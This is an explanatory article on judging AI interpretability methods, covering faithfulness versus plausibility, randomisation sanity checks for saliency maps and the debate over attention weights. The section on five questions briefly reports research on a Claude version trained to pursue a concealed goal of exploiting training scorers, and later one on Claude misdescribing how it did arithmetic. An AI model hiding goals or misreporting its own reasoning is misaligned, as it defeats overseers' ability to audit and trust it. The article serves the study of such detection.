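# Plausible explanations and suitable methods: judging whether an AI interpretation method fits the question

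## What explanation methods are asked to do, and what makes one suitable

An explanation method takes a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, usually together with one input, and produces output meant to show why the model behaves as it does. Some methods colour the parts of an image that mattered to a classification. Others label quantities inside the model, alter those quantities and record the effect, or produce a description in plain English. The field is called explainable AI or interpretability, and most of its work goes into inventing methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to sort 617 papers on the subject from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a study with users.

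The gap matters because an explanation can look right to its reader and still be useless for the decision at hand.

### Trained networks and language models

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. An input, such as an image or a loan application, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same to the resulting list, using its own weights. If *h* is the list that enters a layer, *W* the layer's table of weights, *b* a list of constants and *g* the fixed function, the layer computes *g*(*Wh* + *b*). A layer's activations are the numbers that come out of it. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The last layer produces the output, e.g.,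 one score for "grant" and another for "refuse".

A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on many examples and repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a network trained this way on text. It outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

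Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The review mentions odd cases, including image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a small network that used Fourier transforms to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), a method researchers worked out only in retrospect. A fish classifier that depends on fingers may score well on anglers' photographs and fail on a fish in the sea, and its test score would not reveal this weakness. Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own Claude models, the strategies a model learns in training lie in the billions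 of computations behind every word it writes.

Researchers disagree about how far they have got in understanding such models. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argues that networks may be far more legible than his colleagues had assumed, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models.

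### Five questions

People bring at least five different questions to explanation methods.

- Which inputs mattered? A model labels the sentence "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative, in an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* by Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), and a user wants to know which words tipped it. The usual answer is an attribution, i.e., a score for each part of the input. Attributions over an image form a heat map, or saliency map.
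- Does the model use a given cue? Someone suspects that the fish classifier depends on fingers and wants a yes or a no.
- What does an internal state represent? Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic found activity that they read as "Texas" on the way to this answer. When they replaced it with the activity for "California", the output changed to "Sacramento".
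- What would the model do if the input changed? A refused applicant asks whether she would have got the loan with half the debt.
- Does the model hide a flaw? In another experiment at Anthropic, researchers studied a version of Claude trained to pursue a concealed goal, which was to exploit the biases of the automated scorers used in training. Direct questions rarely brought the goal out, so they searched the model's internal features for it.

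An answer to one of these questions seldom answers another. A bright patch over the fingers in one photograph does not show what the classifier does with thousands of photographs that contain no fingers. The bank can answer the applicant's question without access to activations, by changing the debt figure and running the model again. It is harder to find a suitable method for detecting a hidden flaw, because the investigator does not yet know what to look for, and a method that can only test a specified cue cannot help until somebody has guessed the cue.

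### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms for judging explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either one without the other.

Suppose that a bank trains a classifier on old loan records, with three inputs: income, debt and the hour at which the application arrived. In these records, people who applied at night happened to default more often. Training leaves the classifier with this formula:

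score = 0.5 × *D* + 3 × *N*

Here *D* is debt divided by yearly income, and *N* is 1 for an application that arrived between midnight and five in the morning and 0 for any other. The bank refuses every application that scores above 2. A woman whose debts equal 80% of her yearly income applies at two in the morning. Her score is 0.4 + 3 = 3.4, so the bank refuses her.

A loan officer would find "refused because of high debt" plausible, but the explanation is unfaithful because the applicant would still score 3 and be refused if she had no debt. "Refused because she applied at night" is faithful, even though it sounds like a software fault, since the same application scores 0.4 at noon and is approved.

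In one real case, Claude described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one when asked how it had added 36 and 59. But researchers at Anthropic found two parallel paths inside the model, one that approximated the sum and one that determined its last digit. Their tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation and can introduce artefacts, so their account is also uncertain. The mismatch is understandable, because a language model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote.

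Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in a courtroom, where a judge might mistake it for the real basis of a prediction that someone will reoffend. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) recommends against using plausibility to evaluate methods, but reports that it was the most common criterion in 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed a new method and evaluated it quantitatively, with 68 of them using it.

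Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the calculation, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to go wrong on some inputs. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Faithfulness also depends on what the explanation is taken to mean. Suppose a second classifier refuses anyone who has high debt or applies at night, and the explanation for an applicant who does both mentions only "night". That explanation is correct if it means that applying at night was enough for a refusal, but wrong if it means that the refusal depended on the hour, since the applicant would have been refused for the debt anyway. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace much of the disagreement among faithfulness tests to choices of this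 sort. They show that any two of three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they conclude that the test must be chosen to fit the explanation's intended use.

### Suitability

A method is suitable when its intended users can settle their question with its output. A case from consumer credit shows why a faithful method can still be unsuitable.

Lenders in the United States who refuse an applicant must state the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The notice is also meant to help applicants see where they fell short and correct errors. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, a way of dividing a total among its contributors. The procedure starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's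 values. It records how much each switch raises the predicted risk and averages the result over every possible order. Risk is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of default.

Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with four weak points. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

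| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Credit history gets a share of 2 because it adds nothing in the half of the orders where it switches before utilisation, and the full 4 in the half where it switches afterwards. A notice with room for two reasons will therefore list late payments and inquiries. The shares divide the total correctly, but the notice leaves out the two most useful corrections for an applicant who wants to know what to fix. If her utilisation figure was a clerical error, she has no reason to check it.

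The last column is not a general replacement. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the column would show zero for both. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open which ranking such notices should use.

Different users also need different explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that an explanation of the form "with a different age, the decision would change" can be perfectly faithful but useless to the applicant, who cannot change her age. A regulator looking for age discrimination would presumably find it very useful. In *GFGE* (2026), a framework for organising explanation methods, a developer inspects the data or the model's structure, a domain expert asks whether a prediction fits what is known in the domain, and the affected person asks why the outcome occurred or what could change it. The choice of method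 depends on the question, the available evidence and the consequences of a mistake. According to *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), developers usually need an account of the model's general behaviour, while people subject to a decision need one about their own case.

An unfaithful method can even be suitable for some questions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking maps and so make better decisions about when to accept an answer, although the highlighted words played no special part in producing it. The map is useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer but useless for finding out which words mattered, so the fact that a method improves users' decisions is not evidence that it is faithful.

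Practitioners often choose a method for reasons other than its suitability. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 52.9% had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47.1% because it was popular, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small, and people who like these tools were probably more willing to answer.

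### Checking an explanation when the right one is unknown

The invented loan classifier was easy to judge because its formula fits on one line. Nobody has so short a formula for a large network. Anyone who holds the model can read every weight and activation, but billions of numbers are not a reason that a person can follow. Asking people to rate the explanation does not help because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. Comparing the explanation with human-written reasons tests whether the model decides as a person would, not whether the explanation is faithful. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for faithfulness. These metrics rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with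 Varied Explanations* (2026). A check is of little use unless it can also count against the explanation, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls independence. Three kinds of comparison can meet this condition.

A randomised control applies the same method where there is no learned structure to find, such as to a network with random weights. If the output looks just as good, its plausibility is not evidence about what the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists attribution and even causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible-looking explanations of untrained networks. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations, and standard statistics identified brain regions as predicting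 the emotions shown. Passing a randomised control shows only that the output depends on the weights in some way, so the explanation may still be wrong.

Experimenters plant ground truth by building a cause or a rule into a model or a dataset, so that they know the right explanation in advance. They can write a small network's weights by hand, or train a language model to show a peculiar behaviour (researchers call such a model a "model organism"). But a network may not use what experimenters plant in its data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes datasets in which a different pattern marks each of two classes. A network can learn to answer "class A" by default and look only for the pattern of class B. An explanation method that doesn't find pattern A would then be scored as wrong on the benchmark, even though it describes the network correctly.

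Planting the behaviour in the model itself avoids this problem, but a method's good score may then partly reflect how crudely researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training procedures and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The success of four interpretability methods still varied widely across procedures, and quirks blended into the model's original training were often harder to detect than quirks added afterwards. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also calls for the altered model to keep the original's general abilities, since a damaged model is a poor guide to capable ones.

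A baseline is the simplest alternative that a method has to beat, such as a random version of it or a reader who works without the tool. A method's uplift is how much better the same reader does with the tool than without it. Without the right baseline, a favourable result can be impossible to interpret. Chaszczewicz gives the example of a much-cited study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery better when they saw a model's predictions together with explanations. The study didn't test them with the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed a great deal or nothing. *Pando* (2026), a test built on models with planted decision rules, includes a baseline investigator who gets only sample inputs and outputs, while the others also get an interpretability tool's results. According to Sharkey and colleagues, fair comparisons of this kind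 remain relatively uncommon on tasks that aren't hand-picked.

Even a comparison with a proper baseline shows only whether explanations help in the set-up tested. Chaszczewicz cites two studies of credit-card fraud that recruited the same group of experts to identify fraudulent transactions. One reported better results when the model came with explanations, but the other used a slightly different set-up and found no significant difference.

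## Saliency maps that barely change when the network is randomised

From 2013 onwards, researchers published several methods for making saliency maps and judged the results mostly by eye. A map that highlighted the bird in a photograph looked better than a map of scattered dots. As Chaszczewicz points out, none of the best-known methods came with a quantitative evaluation, and the usual excuse was that nobody knew what the correct map was. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried a randomised control. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, applied the methods again and found that some of the maps hardly changed.

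### How the maps are made

Let *S* be the score that a classifier gives to the class somebody wants explained, and *x* the image, written as a list of pixel values. The plainest saliency map is the gradient, which gives for each pixel the rate at which *S* would rise or fall if the pixel's value changed slightly:

gradient = ∂*S*/∂*x*

A program finds it by backpropagation, i.e., by starting from the score and working back through the layers to the pixels. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

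gradient times input = *x* × ∂*S*/∂*x*

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper behind integrated gradients, gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, *f* climbs from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though *f* would fall from 1 to 0 if the input went to zero. Integrated gradients gets round this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference image *x̄*, usually all black, to the real one:

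integrated gradients = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* dα

With 0 as the reference, the path in the example runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in *f*. In general, the pixels' scores add up to the difference between *S* at the image and *S* at the reference.

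Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also removes every negative signal on the way back. This produces crisp outlines, but the result is no longer the gradient of *S*.

GradCAM works at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small tables of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations. GradCAM weights each grid by the average gradient of *S* over it, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap. Guided GradCAM multiplies this heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the same image.

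### What an unchanged map rules out

The test works because a method cannot answer a question if a change to the model or the data alters the right answer but not the method's output. A reader who relies on that output must give the same answer before and after the change, and at least one of those answers is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues call a change that leaves the output the same an invariance, and they reject a method for a task that requires the output to reflect such a change.

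A saliency map that doesn't depend on the network's weights is unsuitable for questions about what the network learned. It may still reflect the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and could be useful to someone interested in that.

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Suppose training produced the weights (4, 1), re-initialising them gives (1, −2), and the input is (1, 10).

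| | Trained weights (4, 1) | Random weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the function | 14 | −19 |
| Gradient | (4, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Gradient times input | (4, 10) | (1, −20) |
| The same without signs | (4, 10) | (1, 20) |
| The input itself | (1, 10) | (1, 10) |

Suppose we want to know how strongly the function responds to each input. The gradient gives the right answer, which is (4, 1) for the trained function and (1, −2) for the random one. A method that returns the input itself gives (1, 10) for both functions, so it does not measure this response.

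Gradient times input does depend on the weights, but much of that dependence is easy to lose. Without the signs, the second input ranks first under both sets of weights, because 10 is so much larger than 1. With the signs, the order reverses. A heat map that shows only brightness would therefore look much the same for the two functions, although the numbers behind it differ. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives the same values as gradient times input here. (The derivation in the paper ends in half these values, which is a slip in the integral and does not affect the argument.)

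### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

The first test randomises the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and re-initialised its weights in 17 steps. They started at the layer that produces the class scores and worked down towards the pixels, randomising one more block at each step and keeping the earlier ones random. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. They also ran the tests on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

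Their second test randomises the data. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those images. A network can only do this by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of a CT scan. If the map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain the relation between the scan and the diagnosis.

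"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses several measures to compare two maps. Spearman rank correlation measures how closely the maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance; it is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. The paper computes it with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two pictures by their brightness and by how their pixels vary together.

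Gradients and GradCAM passed. Their maps changed when the weights did, and under shuffled labels the GradCAM patches became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the weight test on every network and dataset, as their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the one produced when all the weights were random. Under shuffled labels, both methods' maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

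Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. With several blocks of Inception v3 randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the signs of the scores were ignored. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the scores had changed a great deal even though the picture looked much the same.

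### Why the outline survives

Part of the reason is the multiplication by the input. If the image is a white digit on black, every black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit shows through. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the factor (*x* − *x̄*) from integrated gradients and repeated the randomisation test on an Inception network. The maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the originals was almost half that of the full version. In a text classifier, the maps from both versions changed when the weights did. Each word is represented by many numbers, and the word's score is the sum of their scores. The positive and negative scores tend to cancel, so hardly any of the input's structure is left. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare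 their maps with and without the multiplier.

Guided Backpropagation has no such factor, so its outlines need another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions between light and dark. An edge detector uses no model or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Objects have edges, so the lines fall where a viewer expects the evidence to be, and the viewer is tempted to take them as the reason for the classification.

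A very small network shows how random weights can produce edges. It slides one filter of three by three weights over the image, applies the ReLU, and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is then a sum over the nine filter positions that cover it. Each position contributes one of the filter's weights if its ReLU is on and nothing if it is off. In an even patch of sky all nine are on or all nine are off, so neighbouring pixels get the same value. Along the edge of a wing some are on and some are off, so the value differs from its surroundings even when the weights are untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in deep networks, but they do not prove it.

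### What a pass is worth

A pass shows at most that the weights have some influence on the map. In the two-input example, a method that returns the gradient in the wrong order, (*w*₂, *w*₁), would pass because its output changes whenever the weights do, but it assigns each input the other's influence. A program that prints new random noise on every run would also pass.

Both tests also make only a coarse comparison, between a properly trained network and one that has learned nothing that generalises. A developer usually wants to distinguish two networks that have both learned something, such as one that recognises fish and one that recognises anglers' fingers, and a method can pass both tests but still do this badly.

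Later authors mostly read the tests in this limited way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents them as a condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, calls them necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task. Several critics have argued that a failed test is also hard to interpret.

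### Disputes about measuring the change

A preliminary workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random networks gave explanations similar to those of trained ones, for integrated gradients as well as for the guided methods. This was a broader conclusion than the full study later drew. The earliest objection came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients. In *A Note about*, a reply named after the workshop paper, they traced the result for integrated gradients on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

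Two choices raised the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. The first was to include black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black reference image those pixels score exactly zero for any network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. For example, two lists of random positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 when half of their entries are zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised, and stayed there. They could also account for the remaining correlation, because multiplying one image by two unrelated random lists gives a correlation of 0.42 on average. The second choice was to discard the signs of the scores. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero.

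Adebayo and colleagues responded in the full study by reporting correlations with and without signs, and by also showing maps in two colours, one for positive scores and one for negative. The objection refutes the claim that integrated gradients' numbers ignore the weights, but it is a weaker defence of the maps that people look at, because even in two colours the shape of the digit remained prominent in maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers and that the display needs more work, and they say explicitly that they have not shown such methods to be trustworthy.

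A different problem is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + *C*) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + *C*)

where σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are the variances of two corresponding patches, σ<sub>AB</sub> is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If one of the maps is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is close to its minimum. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that an uninformative random map therefore gets a nearly ideal score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so gradient maps may owe part of their good results to this. The opposite seems to happen to smooth maps. In the original experiments on Inception v3, GradCAM's SSIM stayed as high as that of the two guided methods, although GradCAM counts as a pass and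 they count as failures.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing. Gradient-based methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. On these figures, the noise that averaging can remove explains only a small part of the differences between methods. Their second repair randomises the whole network at once and, instead of comparing maps, measures how much the entropy of the map rises (roughly, how evenly its scores spread over the possible values), on the grounds that a randomised network should give a less orderly explanation.

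### Disputes about whether the map should change

The argument from invariance also assumes that the correct saliency map differs between the trained and randomised networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, doubt this assumption. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained one does. The correct map could then show the digit for both networks, and the maps would be similar because of the dataset. ImageNet photographs may have the same effect, since they mostly show one centred object.

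So they designed tasks in which the right map is known and a random network should not produce it. In one, they deleted the bottom half of every second digit and trained a network to detect the deletion. For a complete digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map was clearly different from the random network's. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

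These results refute the general claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But someone who applies it to an ordinary classifier and an ordinary photograph still gets a picture that a random network could have produced. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that a method for explaining a model should depend on that model. They worry that the test, when performed carefully, is so easy to pass that it no longer distinguishes between methods.

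Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising a network from the top down leaves its lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations persist as well. Suppose that two equally large groups of activations feed a unit with random weights, and one group is ten times as strong as the other. Binder and colleagues prove that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of matching it. Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one layer in such a network, its class scores stayed closely correlated with the old ones. Because the model had barely changed, its explanation shouldn't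 have changed much either.

This criticism is weaker against the final step of the test, in which every weight is random. Guided Backpropagation still gave the same picture at that step in the original experiments, and its remaining defence is the objection about the choice of images.

There is also direct evidence in favour of a method that fails the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues took the patches that each map ranked highest, replaced them one by one with blurred copies and recorded how far the class score fell. The score should fall quickly if the map has found what the model depends on. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses fixed rules to distribute the class score backwards through the layers. This method also keeps much of its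 map under randomisation, and several of the team had helped to invent it. The result is less decisive than it looks, because blurring mainly removes edges and a map of edges might do well for that reason alone. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that the test gives the model partly implausible images and that its results depend on how the images are altered.

They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass by how much their maps change.

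### How others have used the tests

The randomisation tests have spread beyond image classification, and the results suggest that a verdict applies to a particular combination of method, model and data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on three systems that locate objects in photographs. The outcome depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. With one detector, EfficientDet-D0, even Guided Backpropagation passed comfortably, because that network contains no ReLUs. Guided Backpropagation therefore has no negative signals to delete and reduces to the ordinary gradient. Padmanabhan and colleagues scored how much the maps changed by visually inspecting 15 detections, so the ranking of the detectors is tentative.

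SmoothGrad did well in the original study, but a recent test on crop diseases gave a less favourable result. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports rank correlations for 40 images of apple leaves:

| Part of the network randomised | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Output layer and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

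*FedXCrop* treats this as a partial failure of SmoothGrad and warns readers to discount the method's better score at locating diseased spots. This is a sensible use of the test, but the objection about lower layers applies here too, because the correlations are high only while most of the network is still intact.

Other recent work takes some of the criticism into account. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of models of the Earth's atmosphere, randomises all weights at once and repeats this with five random seeds. It also measures how closely each explanation resembles the raw input, which checks directly for the problem that the edge detector exposed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs the top-down version but cites its shortcomings and treats it as a complementary diagnostic. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation metrics, lists several variants of the weight test and notes that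 it suits any type of explanation whose similarity can be measured.

The tests have also entered guidance for auditors. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an AI assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, requires developers to document a "sanity check" of any explanation method they have built in. The check must show that the method gives insight into the particular model. In the catalogue's example, the label test, developers retrain the classifier on randomised labels. If the heat maps stay very similar, the method is probably closer to an edge detector than to an explanation. Developers must also justify the design of the check and the choice of test data for their own application. A separate item requires them to test the explanations against criteria set for that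 application, such as whether similar images get similar heat maps.

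## Attention weights as explanations of text classifiers

Many text classifiers contain an attention layer, which assigns a weight to every word. These weights are similar to a saliency map but require no extra calculation on the finished model, and researchers often displayed them as a heat map to explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that these heat maps can mislead. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that their main argument proved less than it seemed to.

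### A weighted average over words

The classifiers in this dispute turn each word into a list of numbers. An encoder, usually a bidirectional LSTM (a network that passes over the text in both directions and carries information from word to word), then produces a new list *h*<sub>t</sub> for each position *t*. This list also reflects the surrounding words. The attention layer computes a score *s*<sub>t</sub> for each position and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

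α<sub>t</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>)

The classifier averages the lists with these weights and computes its output from the average:

*ŷ* = σ(θ · Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub>*h*<sub>t</sub>)

Here θ is a list of output weights, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a classifier reads the review "utterly dull film", and *ŷ* is the probability that the review is positive. The words' attention scores are 0.69, 1.95 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 2, 7 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The classifier only multiplies and adds the *h*<sub>t</sub> before applying σ, so the prediction can be calculated from the weights and one number per word, θ · *h*<sub>t</sub>. The table gives this number for two invented encoders.

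| | "utterly" | "dull" | "film" | Prediction | Prediction with all the weight on "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | | |
| Encoder that processes each word alone | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.5 |
| Encoder that mixes in the context | −3 | −4 | −3.5 | 0.023 | 0.029 |

Both classifiers classify the review as negative, and both heat maps highlight "dull". With the first encoder, the prediction depends heavily on which position gets the attention weight. The second encoder has spread the negative meaning over all three positions, so moving the weight barely changes the prediction.

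Understandably, people took the weights for a ready-made explanation. The classifier computes them anyway, and because they add up to 1, a weight of 0.7 looks like 70% of the reason. They are also part of the classifier's calculation rather than an explanation made up afterwards.

### Moving the weights

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". Their classifier gave it a clearly negative score of 0.01, and the heat map highlighted "waste". They then constructed a different set of attention weights that highlighted "was" and also produced 0.01. A reader of the second map would conclude that "was" drove the score, but the two words cannot both be mainly responsible.

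They looked for the same problem in classifiers of reviews, news and medical records, and in models that answer questions or compare sentences. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews from the IMDb website, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two measures put a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. For newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1. The gradient and leave-one-out measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

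Jain and Wallace do not assume that gradients show each word's true importance, and they concede that unimportant words may add noise to τ. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the low τ, because τ on IMDb rose to about 0.65 with an encoder that processed each word separately.

Next they randomly shuffled the weights 100 times per text, without changing the lists *h*<sub>t</sub>. For the "waste" review, the median change in the output was 0.006. Many other predictions also barely changed, including some where a single word had held most of the weight.

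Finally, they searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. Their measure of difference runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that do not overlap, and for many texts the search found weights close to that maximum. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception in both tests. A few words determine the prediction in those records, so moving the weight away from them changed it.

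### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but disputed what the alternative weights showed. They argue that attention offers one possible explanation, so the existence of another does not show that the first is false. For an average IMDb review of 179 words, the classifier reduces 179 lists to a single score, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same score.

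They also object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched for new weights separately for each text. Perhaps no trained model would produce such weights. Jain and Wallace had themselves acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

To find out, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimised

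difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Such models do exist. One of them scored 0.906 on IMDb, against 0.902 for the original, with an average difference in attention of 0.405 on the scale that ends at 0.69. (These scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds.) But the weights were harder to move than the earlier search had suggested. In one review, that search had put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, whereas the trained imitator still spread it over several.

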